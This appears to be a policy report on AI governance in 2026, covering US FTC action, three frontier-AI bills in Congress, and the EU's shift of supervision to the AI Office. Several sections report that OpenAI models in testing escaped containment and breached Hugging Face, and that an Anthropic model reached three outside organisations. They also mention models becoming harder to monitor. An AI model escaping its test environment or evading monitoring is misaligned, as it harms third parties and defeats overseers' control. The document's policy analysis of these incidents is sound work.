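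Of the four leaders, Ferguson has the clearest legal power over AI companies. The FTC can investigate and sue most businesses for "unfair or deceptive" practices under a law that long predates AI. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they tested chatbots that children might use as companions. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

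The FTC could give the September accord more force than its wording suggests. If a company publicly promised to hire an auditor and secretly did not, the commission could treat this as deception. But it generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the law against deceptive or unfair practices, and a dangerous model does not necessarily involve either. Ferguson is also in an awkward position, because he helps lead a group that relies on companies' cooperation while his agency investigates two of them.

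The government's testing centre at the Commerce Department, by contrast, has no representative among the Force's four leaders.

### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major proposals on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

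| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main control | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Binding federal standards and power to block release |
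| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| Status | Revised bill, not passed | Introduced in the Senate, not passed | Discussion draft |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have put an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge, according to Capitol Releases, a site that republishes congressional statements. The revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws. That change may be why Obernolte, who had been the bill's best-known Republican supporter, has not formally joined the revised version, but the sources do not establish his reason. Trahan says they are still talking.

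The SAFE AI Act grew out of an outline that its three sponsors published on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, so Hugging Face might have had a claim against OpenAI. The testing centre, which relies on voluntary agreements, would become a powerful regulator that could limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require people to oversee their development. Most of these measures would start only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

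Hashim and colleagues see the approval that Schiff's bill requires as a formal version of what the administration already does. A licence would at least give the developer a legal decision to challenge, instead of an informal request from the White House.

Lawmakers would have to act very quickly to pass any of these proposals before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

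### The case for one national rule

A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a strict rule in California can change the model people in Texas get, even though Texans cannot vote for California's governor. A model that helps somebody attack a power grid is also a problem for the whole country, and the federal government has classified intelligence that California's emergency office lacks.

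The sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act also wanted to prevent a "patchwork" of state rules, according to Capitol Releases. From January 2027, a developer might have to report the same incident to New York within 72 hours, to California within 15 days and to the Super Intelligence Force immediately. If the three used different forms and definitions, staff would spend the first days of an emergency working out what to report to each.

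This argument is weaker for frontier models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus on requiring companies to write and publish safety frameworks. A company can largely use the same document in California and New York. The heaviest duties also fall on large companies, which can afford lawyers in both states. The patchwork is a more serious problem for small firms that sell hiring or medical software, because state rules on those products vary more.

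### The case for state experiment

California's response to the Hugging Face hack is a recent example of what states can do. Within a month of the hack, a state official had told legislators that the law did not cover it. On 22 August, Chen reported that OpenAI wanted SB 53 amended (*OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024 (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). On 18 November, California published its next steps towards mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

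California has not fixed the gap yet, but it had a law to improve while Congress was still discussing what a first law should contain. State laws also protect against sudden changes in federal policy. Biden's requirement that developers report safety tests ended when Trump revoked the executive order behind it, but California's SB 53 stayed in force after Trump's order against state AI laws.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, argues that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". In Steinhauser's view, the June 2026 draft failed this test because states had already done more for children and consumers (ArcaMax). Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but argued that the harm from its sweeping preemption outweighed the benefits.

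Supporters of state experiments tend to overlook how far the harm from a mistake can spread. A state's mistakes in licensing hairdressers mostly stay within its borders, but a frontier model that California supervises poorly can do damage anywhere. Other states may also learn little from California's incident reports, because those reports are confidential. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve colleagues (2026), argues that California's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and the world, so more openness about what the state learns would be especially useful.

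Congress could remove much of the duplication without displacing stronger state laws. If it created a federal reporting duty at least as strict as California's, the state's emergency office could accept it under SB 53, and a developer could follow one set of reporting rules for both governments. New York would have to agree to a similar arrangement. But this would help in a case like the Hugging Face hack only if the federal duty covered break-ins that injure nobody.

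## How the EU moved supervision to the AI Office, November 2025 to August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office alone has supervised many AI systems that member states' authorities could previously have checked, such as chatbots from the companies that develop general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, made this change.

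### From shared to exclusive supervision

Article 75 of the 2024 Act already gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over an AI system if the same company had developed both the system and the general-purpose model it was based on. The old wording, which Osborne Clarke shows as deleted text, did not exclude national authorities, so the Office and a national authority could have investigated the same chatbot and reached different conclusions. A developer might also have avoided the Office's supervision by having a subsidiary build the chatbot.

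On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to centralise this oversight. The Office's power would become exclusive and would extend to AI in very large online platforms and search engines, which the Commission designates under the Digital Services Act because at least 45 million people in the EU use them each month. For other systems, the proposal still required the same provider to have developed both the model and the system, according to *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

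The Commission estimated that its new tasks would require 53 full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff. It expected member states to save money because they would have fewer systems to supervise. The 53 posts amount to about two per member state, which seems modest for work that 27 countries would otherwise do.

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, saying the amendments were technical and left no policy options it could usefully compare. That reason is hard to accept for Article 75, because the EU could have kept supervision shared or centralised only cross-border cases, and governments soon proposed both.

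The proposal also left the Office's enforcement powers, including its power to impose fines, to a later act that the Commission itself would adopt.

### An early warning about a gap

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) issued a joint opinion on 20 January 2026. According to the Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados, they worried that national authorities might be unable to act when the AI Office had not acted and did not intend to. DLA Piper's *Navigating Simplification Without Sacrificing Safeguards* (2026) adds that they wanted a clear definition of which general-purpose models would bring a system under the Office's exclusive supervision.

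The EDPB and EDPS also wanted to protect the EDPS's job of overseeing AI in EU institutions, which the proposal mentioned only in its preamble. In their press release, they asked lawmakers to define the AI Office's role in the proposal's legally binding articles (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

### What member states said in February 2026

Cyprus, which then chaired the meetings of EU governments, circulated a second compromise text on 18 February and asked for comments by 26 February. This draft extended the Office's power to companies in the same corporate group and wrote most of its enforcement powers directly into the Act. *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (Council of the EU, 2026) contains replies from 21 governments, at least 15 of which commented on the AI Office's new role.

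Spain did not object to exclusive supervision, and Sweden supported several of the changes. France had not finished studying the text and reserved its position. Others had more serious objections.

**Police, courts and public authorities.** The Netherlands feared that AI Office inspectors could enter government offices, police stations or courts that used AI. Finland said it was studying this concern. Austria wanted national authorities to keep supervising all high-risk AI for law enforcement, migration, justice and elections, as well as all prohibited practices. It pointed out that a police force might develop its own general-purpose model and build tools on it, which would put the force under the Office's supervision. Austria believed that only a body "independent from political functions" should have such access, and that the Office was not one. Poland worried about the personal data of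 millions of people in public databases.

Germany supported central supervision of platforms and of most systems from developers of models with systemic risk, but it did not want the AI Office to replace specialised authorities such as financial supervisors. It also objected that responsibility for supervision would depend on who had developed the model rather than on how risky the system was. Ireland asked who would supervise a credit scoring tool whose provider had also developed the model, since another article gave that job to financial supervisors.

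Estonia doubted that the draft respected the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot do the job well enough themselves, and it wanted to limit the Office to cross-border cases. Ireland, where many large platforms have their European headquarters, proposed that the Office supervise AI in platforms only if the authority in the platform's home country had not acted. It thought the EU should first find out whether a similar division of work under the Digital Services Act had worked.

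The draft used the term "same undertaking" for companies that belong together. Poland wanted a test based on how companies actually work together, so that a developer could not avoid the AI Office's supervision by setting up a formally separate firm. Czechia and Italy found the term unclear, and Italy suggested "group" instead.

The Netherlands repeated the data protection bodies' warning that nobody else could act on a case if the AI Office declined it. Slovakia wanted national authorities to be able to raise concerns without waiting for the Office to ask.

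Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May (Digital Policy Alert). Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The regulation entered into force on 27 July. The Office's exclusive powers have applied since 2 August (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*).

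### What the AI Office now supervises alone

The new Article 75 puts two groups of systems under the Office's supervision. The first consists of systems based on a general-purpose model, where the same provider, or two providers in the same undertaking, developed the model and the system. The second consists of systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine, regardless of who developed the model.

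The final text of the European Union contains several exceptions, all of which limit only the first group:

| What stays with national authorities | Example | When it entered the text |
|---|---|---|
| AI related to products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I | Software in a medical device or a lift | In the November 2025 proposal |
| High-risk AI for critical infrastructure | A system that helps control the electricity supply | By the February draft |
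| AI that police or border authorities provide | A tool that a police force builds on its own model | After February |
| AI that financial institutions provide, if directly connected with their financial services | A bank's credit scoring tool | After February |
| High-risk AI for the administration of justice | A tool that helps judges research the law | After February |

Germany got much of what it wanted for finance. Austria and the Netherlands got less, because the police exception depends on who provides the system rather than who uses it. If a model developer sells its own evidence software to the police in Germany, the AI Office supervises the developer, even though Germany set up an independent chamber for high-risk police AI. The justice exception also does not cover AI meant to influence elections, which the Act puts in the same category as justice AI.

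The exception for police, border authorities and financial institutions is badly drafted. It applies to systems from all three "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)", but Article 74(6) concerns only financial institutions. Read literally, the exception would rarely apply to police systems. Lawmakers presumably meant the condition to apply only to financial institutions, but a court may have to confirm this.

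The rule for AI in platforms has no such exceptions. If a very large platform built a credit scoring tool into its service, the AI Office would supervise it under the wording, even though the financial supervisor would still oversee a bank's own tool.

The final text keeps the word "undertaking" but does not define it. In EU competition law, the word covers companies that act as a single economic unit, usually a parent and the companies it controls. If courts read it the same way here, a developer cannot avoid the Office's supervision by setting up a subsidiary, which was Poland's concern. But it remains unclear how much influence one company must have over another for the two to count as one undertaking. If a software firm owned 30 per cent of a model developer and had two seats on its board, the Office and a national authority could disagree about who supervises the firm's products.

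The European Data Protection Supervisor continues to supervise AI that EU institutions provide or use. The preamble states this expressly, but Article 75 does not, despite the request in January. The Supervisor can still rely on Article 74, which names it as the market surveillance authority for those institutions.

### When the Office supervises users

Under the Act, a "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. The AI Office supervises deployers only if they also provide the system or belong to the same undertaking as the provider. National authorities supervise all other deployers.

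Suppose a model developer sells a chatbot to a city council and also uses it to answer its own customers. The Office supervises the developer in both roles, while a national authority supervises the council. This partly meets the Dutch objection, since the Office cannot enforce the council's duties. The Office might still need access to the council's data or AI system to investigate the developer, and the national authority must then assist it. Poland had asked for such a rule.

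### What the Office and national authorities owe each other

Providers of high-risk systems under the Office's supervision must report serious incidents to the Office instead of a national authority. The Office must promptly pass the relevant information to the market surveillance authority in the country where the provider, or its legal representative, is based. Portugal had asked what would happen when an incident needed action in a particular country. This only partly resolves the question, because the harm may occur outside the country where the provider is based. If an Irish company's system harmed somebody in Portugal, the rule would require the Office to inform Ireland but not Portugal.

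Before banning, restricting, withdrawing or recalling a system, the Office must notify the authority responsible for each national market affected. It must also consult, "where appropriate", the authorities that apply the Act. The February draft had made consultation optional, using the word "may", and Austria had asked for it to be mandatory. Neither rule lets a national authority block the decision.

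When the Office needs help with an inspection, national authorities must provide it. They can also inspect a company on the Office's behalf, using their powers under national law.

A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to act. The request must go through the country's single point of contact, name the company, describe the facts, and identify the rules the company may have broken. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, giving its reasons if it refuses. If it accepts, it must keep the contact point informed of major developments and the outcome. The law sets no deadline for finishing the investigation.

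The procedure assumes that every country has a single point of contact, but only eight countries were on the Commission's list in April. Article 75a also lets an authority that merely has "reason to suspect" a breach send the Office a request. That provision doesn't mention the contact point, but it sets no deadline for a reply.

The Omnibus did not change the 2024 rule for national authorities' own investigations of high-risk systems. If an authority cannot get information about a system's underlying model despite all appropriate efforts, the Office must supply, within 30 days, the information it considers relevant.

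Governments had also made narrower requests in February, with mixed results:

| Request | Country | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| A right to refuse to help the Office when this would seriously disrupt an authority's own work | Sweden | No explicit right, but authorities "may", rather than must, investigate on the Office's behalf |
| National investigations for the Office only where the nature or scale of the case justifies them | Malta | No such condition |
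| The same power for every authority to order companies to keep data | Czechia | An explicit power for the Office only |
| A duty to share what outside experts find | Spain | The Office must share it with the relevant national authorities |
| A procedure for authorities that disagree with the Office's decision | Spain and Austria | No such procedure in the new articles |
| The same requirements of independence and resources as for national authorities | Austria | "Adequate resources", but no matching rule on independence |
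| A duty to coordinate with cybersecurity authorities | Poland | Not in Article 75 |

A government that disagrees with the Office can still challenge its decision before the EU's Court of Justice, as it can with other Commission decisions. A court challenge is much slower than the procedure for disputes over national bans.

### Checks before sale and a European sandbox

Some high-risk systems, including some biometric identification systems, need an outside check before sale. The Commission is now responsible for these checks if the system falls under the Office's exclusive supervision. Spain feared this would undermine the Commission's independence, since it might later have to investigate a system it had approved. The February draft let the Commission delegate the checks to notified bodies, and the final text requires it to do so. The notified body still acts on the Commission's behalf,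 so the Commission would have some interest in defending the result.

The Office may also set up a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies develop and test new systems under supervision before selling them. It would be open to systems that the Office alone supervises and would give priority to small and medium-sized companies. The Commission planned to open it in 2028. Member states must have national sandboxes ready by 2 August 2027.

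### Investigations

Under Article 75a, the Office can open an investigation if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. It can act on its own initiative, after a complaint or after a national request. It must notify the company when the investigation starts, but it may begin gathering evidence before then.

The Office can ask a company for information by "simple request" or by formal decision. The company may ignore a simple request, but it can be fined for a misleading answer. If the request is made by formal decision, the company must answer correctly and completely. The Office can also order a company to explain its system, give access to it and keep any data the Office may need for its investigation.

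Inspectors can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The Office must tell the national authority before an inspection. If the company obstructs the inspectors, the national authority must help them, and can call the police if necessary. In countries where inspectors need a court's permission, a national judge checks that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive. The judge may ask why the Office suspects a breach, but may not demand its case file or decide whether the inspection is necessary.

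Austria thought many of these provisions were unnecessary, because EU product safety law already gives market surveillance authorities similar powers, and could weaken the Office. The preamble gives some support to the second concern. According to it, the Office may not use a general power to get around a limit that the new articles place on a specific one. The detailed rules do give companies clearer rights, and they settle in the law itself what the Commission had wanted to decide later.

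### Commitments and fines

A company under investigation can offer commitments to change its behaviour. Under Article 75b, the Office can make these commitments binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its commitments, or the information the company supplied was incomplete or misleading.

Commitments can solve a problem faster than a legal dispute. For example, the provider of a hiring tool might agree to remove a biased feature within a month and pay for independent tests. But the Office would close the case without establishing a breach, which could make it harder for rejected applicants to claim compensation. Austria objected that product safety law doesn't need such deals because it requires companies to correct faults. The Office must at least publish the main content of the decision.

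If the company does not offer adequate commitments, the Office sends it preliminary findings and says what measures it is considering. The company can see the evidence in the file, except for confidential information and the Office's correspondence with national authorities. Under Article 75c, the Office can then find a breach, order the company to correct it and impose a fine.

The maximum fines are the same as those the Act sets for other companies. For most breaches, including broken commitments, the limit is the same as for developers of general-purpose models. For prohibited practices, the limit is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Smaller companies have lower limits.

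The Office can also impose daily payments of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate or comply. A company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day, could owe up to €5 million for every day of delay. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any of these penalties. The money goes into the EU's budget. The Office can also recover the cost of its investigation from a company that broke the rules.

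### Three recruitment tools

Suppose a Spanish supermarket chain starts using AI to rank job applicants in January 2028, a month after the high-risk duties for recruitment begin to apply. A 58-year-old applicant from Seville suspects that the tool marks down older people. The tool runs on a general-purpose model from an American developer whose legal representative is in Dublin. Assume Spain has passed its AI law, so its AI agency, AESIA, supervises hiring software.

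#### A tool from the model's own developer

If the American developer also provides the recruitment tool, the AI Office supervises the developer and AESIA supervises the supermarket. The case could proceed as follows:

1. The applicant complains to AESIA. She could also complain directly to the AI Office.
2. AESIA checks whether the supermarket followed the tool's instructions and had competent staff overseeing the rankings. It finds no fault with the supermarket, but the rankings suggest that the tool itself is biased.
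3. On 1 March AESIA, which is also Spain's single point of contact, asks the Office to act. The Office must reply by 1 July.
4. The Office agrees and opens an investigation. It orders the developer to hand over its test results and sends a copy of the order to the Irish authority. If it wants to inspect premises in Dublin, it must tell the Irish authority first.
5. The Office sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer can contest them or offer commitments.
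6. If the Office decides to take the tool off the Spanish market, it must notify AESIA beforehand.

The developer might discover the bias before AESIA does. A breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights counts as a serious incident, so the developer would have to report it to the Office. The Office would pass the report to Ireland, and AESIA might hear of it only later.

Spain's equality bodies might also want the tool's documents. Austria had asked lawmakers to state that the Office must supply such documents for systems it supervises. The article on rights bodies still mentions only market surveillance authorities, but the preamble says the Office has the same responsibilities as those authorities. An equality body should therefore be able to ask the Office for the documents.

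#### A tool from an unrelated company

Now suppose a small firm in Valencia develops the recruitment tool and pays to use the American model. AESIA supervises both the firm and the supermarket, while the AI Office supervises only the model.

AESIA can demand the firm's documents and test data without asking Brussels. Because the case concerns discrimination, it must also inform and cooperate with the responsible equality body. If AESIA cannot tell whether the bias comes from the firm's instructions or the model, it first tries to get the missing information from the companies. If that fails and AESIA asks the Office for it on 1 March, the Office must supply the information it considers relevant by 31 March.

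If AESIA finds a breach, it can order the firm to correct the tool and, if the firm does nothing, ban it in Spain, as Portugal did in the emergency call case. But AESIA cannot order the American developer to retrain its model. If the model caused the breach, the firm may have to switch to another model while the Office decides whether to investigate.

If the American developer bought the Valencia firm, the AI Office would take over supervising the firm, even though the tool, the supermarket and the risk to applicants would be the same.

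#### A tool inside a very large platform

In the third case, the supermarket advertises its jobs on a website that the Commission has designated as a very large online platform. The website ranks the applicants with its own tool. The AI Office supervises the website's operator, regardless of which company developed the model.

The Digital Services Act already requires such platforms to assess risks, reduce them and pay for independent audits. According to the Omnibus's preamble, checks on the AI start with these assessments, risk-reduction measures and audits. The Commission staff who enforce the Digital Services Act examine them and may ask the AI Office for an opinion. The Office can still open its own investigation under the AI Act, following the same steps as for the developer's tool.

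Both teams work for the Commission, but they too need the company's agreement before using information obtained under one law to enforce the other. They must also take account of earlier fines for the same conduct so that the total remains proportionate.

AESIA supervises the supermarket's use of the ranking tool and can ask the Office to investigate the website. If the website's operator used the tool to hire its own staff, the Office would supervise that use too.

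The Valencia firm could also have two supervisors for one product. If the website built the firm's tool into its service, the wording of Article 75 would put the firm under the AI Office for that version. AESIA would still supervise the version the firm sells directly to employers.

### Consistency for developers, but not for similar products

Central supervision is most useful for products that people use in the same form across the EU. A model developer can deal with one authority instead of authorities in 27 countries, and one country's inspectors do not have to repeat another's tests. The Office can also examine a model and the system built on it together, which makes it easier to find the source of a bias.

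Supervision by the AI Office also helps where countries have been slow to prepare. According to the Future of Life Institute, only nine member states had appointed both kinds of national authority by June 2026. Without the Office, some of the others might have had nobody to enforce the rules against a large AI company.

But Germany was right that the new boundary is not based on risk. Two recruitment tools based on the same model can have different supervisors because of who owns the companies that made them. The AI Office might accept a test for age bias that AESIA considers inadequate. The AI Board can propose a common approach, but it cannot require either to follow it.

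The Office's expertise is also a weaker reason for it to supervise tools than models. The Office knows how developers train and test models, but an employment authority may know more about how Spanish supermarkets recruit staff. The Office can borrow national experts if their authority agrees. This would help most in unusual cases but would not give the Office daily contact with employers and job applicants.

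### Distance, conflicts of interest and national capacity

The applicant in Seville could face a long wait, because AESIA might need several weeks to prepare its request and then four months to learn whether the Office will act. If the Office refuses, AESIA cannot use the AI Act against the developer. Spain's data protection and equality bodies could still act under their own laws, so the gap is smaller than the Netherlands suggested. But those bodies could not enforce the AI Act's duties on testing and documentation.

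The duty to give reasons only partly addresses the warnings of January and February. Lawmakers could have let the national authority take temporary measures in its own market if the Office refused or missed its deadline. This would have kept the Office in charge of most cases while giving it a reason to reply on time. Companies would have faced some risk of differing national decisions, but only in cases where the Office had not acted.

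The Commission also has other interests in AI. It said in the memorandum to its proposal that it wanted Europe to pursue "an AI-first approach", and it negotiates trade with the United States, where many of the largest model developers are based. A commissioner could be tempted to delay a fine that might discourage investment or disrupt trade talks. National governments face similar temptations, but the Act requires their market surveillance authorities to be independent. Lawmakers did not extend this requirement to the AI Office when they enlarged its powers.

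The Commission's record in competition law is somewhat reassuring, since it has fined Google several billion euros despite having similar political and commercial interests. Publication of the Office's decisions and review by the Court of Justice should also discourage obvious favouritism. But these safeguards work best against bad decisions and do much less when the Office quietly decides not to open a case, unless a national authority has asked for one and is entitled to a reply.

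National authorities could lose skills as well as cases. Poland expected that if a few companies continued to dominate the market for models, most AI supervision would in effect move to the Commission. The Netherlands expected the same result because smaller organisations were finding it easier to develop their own models, which would bring their systems under the Office too. Neither government gave figures, but under the new rules the Office's share would grow in both situations.

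A smaller caseload would make it harder for national authorities to justify hiring AI specialists, but they would still need them for products such as the Valencia firm's tool, for employers and public bodies that use AI, and for inspections on the Office's behalf. Sweden's concern about resources is therefore reasonable. The Office can recover its costs from companies that break the rules, but the new articles do not require it to share this money with the national authorities that helped it.

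## The first months of operation in Brussels and Seoul, August to December 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026, and sent developers its first formal requests within four weeks. By 6 December it had not opened a formal investigation into any AI company or fined one under the AI Act. In South Korea, the National AI Strategy Committee met in full on 6 November for the first time since February. It approved a common approach to new AI laws, seven task forces and a plan for sharing government data.

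### The first requests for information

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the first requests in an interview on 26 August, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people, or AI, from stealing those models, how much access they give to outside evaluators, how they act on outside safety advice, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies. She said some developers had not received a request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

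The Commission also asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and many had published little or nothing. The Commission wrote to companies that had not published the summary or answered its informal questions. This was a practical place to start, because officials can see that a summary is missing without testing a model.

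If a company ignores a formal request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company for not replying.

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Two teams inside the Commission, the AI Office and the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, now have duties towards the same product. Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank interface, recommended that the teams connect their risk assessments and develop a shared way of rating risks. Freeman and Rossi warned that merging agencies may only move a coordination problem inside the merged body, and the oversight of ChatGPT is a small example.

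### How Brussels handled the Hugging Face hack

The AI Office's most important case so far concerns the break-in at Hugging Face, which nobody had to report to California's emergency office. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that the company had told law enforcement about the attack without knowing who was responsible. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI said that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and caused the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

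OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act, according to an earlier Euractiv report. It also voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, as did Anthropic, one of whose models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. The Office found these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews.

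The scientific panel became involved at a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October. The same day, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from the two companies. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel has since contributed questions to the requests. The Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security.

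By late November the Commission had also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Public accounts do not make clear how many separate requests the two companies received.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson responded that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Earlier headlines that the EU was "investigating" the two companies were correct only if the word includes requesting information.

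The panel's contribution was modest but useful. Its members had been in office only since June, and they could help improve the questions but had no power to demand answers. The Commission's account does not mention a qualified alert, the panel's formal warning about a dangerous model. An alert would have added little once OpenAI had admitted what happened.

National market surveillance authorities had no power to investigate the models, which only the AI Office supervises. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. Whether OpenAI sent its report to any national authority is not public.

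The role of cybersecurity bodies is equally unclear. The Commission's account of the panel's work does not mention ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, or the national teams that respond to computer attacks. ENISA has a permanent seat on the advisory forum, which the AI Office briefed on its enforcement work on 16 November, four months after the attack. The agency therefore had at least one formal opportunity to learn about the case. But an attack like this one can spread to other companies within hours, so a cybersecurity team would need the technical details much sooner. The companies or the Commission may have shared them privately.

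The Commission has not published OpenAI's notification, its own requests or the replies, so outsiders cannot check whether the attacks reached any organisation in the EU. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups and their supporters, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote that AI systems had attacked European IT systems. That may be true, but the Commission was still asking the companies about it in the autumn.

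### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during a test?

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the case as a test of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a developer places a model on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the hack therefore probably falls outside the Act's reporting duties. If so, OpenAI may have notified the EU as a precaution.

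The exemption may not cover every model involved. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models took part, including Sol, the company's flagship. According to KQED, the models included one that OpenAI had not yet released, which suggests that Sol was already on sale. The exemption covers only testing "prior to" release, so the Commission would have a stronger case over Sol than over the unreleased model. OpenAI could reply that it was using Sol to develop a future product.

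Article 2(8) also says that the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The Act defines such tests as trials of an AI system for its intended purpose. The agents attacked a real company, but OpenAI had intended them to stay in a closed environment, so this provision may not help the Commission.

People who spoke to Bloomberg suggested a different approach, treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act's preamble gives this some support, because it says that developers of models with systemic risk should take measures throughout a model's life. The Commission could argue that a developer with a model on the market must also consider what that model might do in the developer's own laboratory. But a preamble cannot override an article, so the EU's Court of Justice might have to decide.

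OpenAI could also object that a fine for what it did in July would be retroactive. Developers' duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026, about two weeks after the hack became public. The Commission can also examine the companies' conduct after that date by asking what they have changed since, and a penalty for that later conduct would be less open to the objection.

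Lawmakers had a good reason for the exemption, since researchers should not have to complete a regulator's paperwork before every experiment. They probably assumed a model could do little harm before its release. Küsters describes a group of model instances that shared ways of attacking systems, rather than a single rogue agent, and doubts that monitoring the models' written reasoning gives much protection in practice. Reviewers can find a warning sign in one record afterwards, but a developer would need a system that flags it as millions of records come in. California's law did not cover the same hack because nobody was hurt, and EU law may not cover it because the agents were in a test.

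### Are 36 evaluators enough?

Just before the new powers took effect, the unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 people, according to Stan. In September, the New York Times put the AI Office's safety unit at about 40 people, according to Uuk. The two figures are close enough to support each other.

The 36 officials are only part of the AI Office, which had more than 125 staff in May. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), an article on a Czech technology site, treats them as the entire European enforcement team and concludes that companies should fear complaints more than routine checks. This is misleading because it leaves out the Office's other units and the national authorities that supervise most AI systems. The conclusion may still be right for the most advanced models, since 36 people cannot examine every new version.

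AI Founders also reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter to increase staff to 160 by 2030. The short article doesn't name the think tanks or mention a reply from the Commission, so it is weak evidence of what they requested. If the 160 covers only the evaluation unit, the unit would be larger than the entire Office was in May. If it covers the whole Office, the request is modest, because the Commission estimated that its new work on AI systems would need 53 posts.

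The November letter to EU leaders pointed out that the strictest duties rely on what developers declare about themselves, and called for the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. More staff would help with this. The AI Office is now assessing replies from two companies that know far more about the incidents than it does, and an evaluator who could rerun part of a test would be more likely to notice an incomplete answer.

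Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted, according to Uuk. He thought the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such fast developments. His criticism is a little harsh on the first month, when the Office acted quickly, but more convincing for the autumn. OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July, and the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's replies more than four months later.

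### Three advisory bodies begin to talk to each other

The EU's three advisory bodies on AI all met within eight days in November. The advisory forum met on 16 November, adopted its rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs to two-year terms, according to Uuk. Laura Lázaro Cabrera, of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, represents non-commercial members, and Catarina Santos Nunes, of the Portuguese company Starkdata, represents commercial ones. The forum therefore had no elected leaders for most of the time the Commission was handling the Hugging Face case.

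Jean Carberry, who chaired the AI Board, attended the forum's meeting with the chair and vice-chair of the scientific panel. Two days later, Lázaro Cabrera and the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, attended the Board's meeting in Brussels, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

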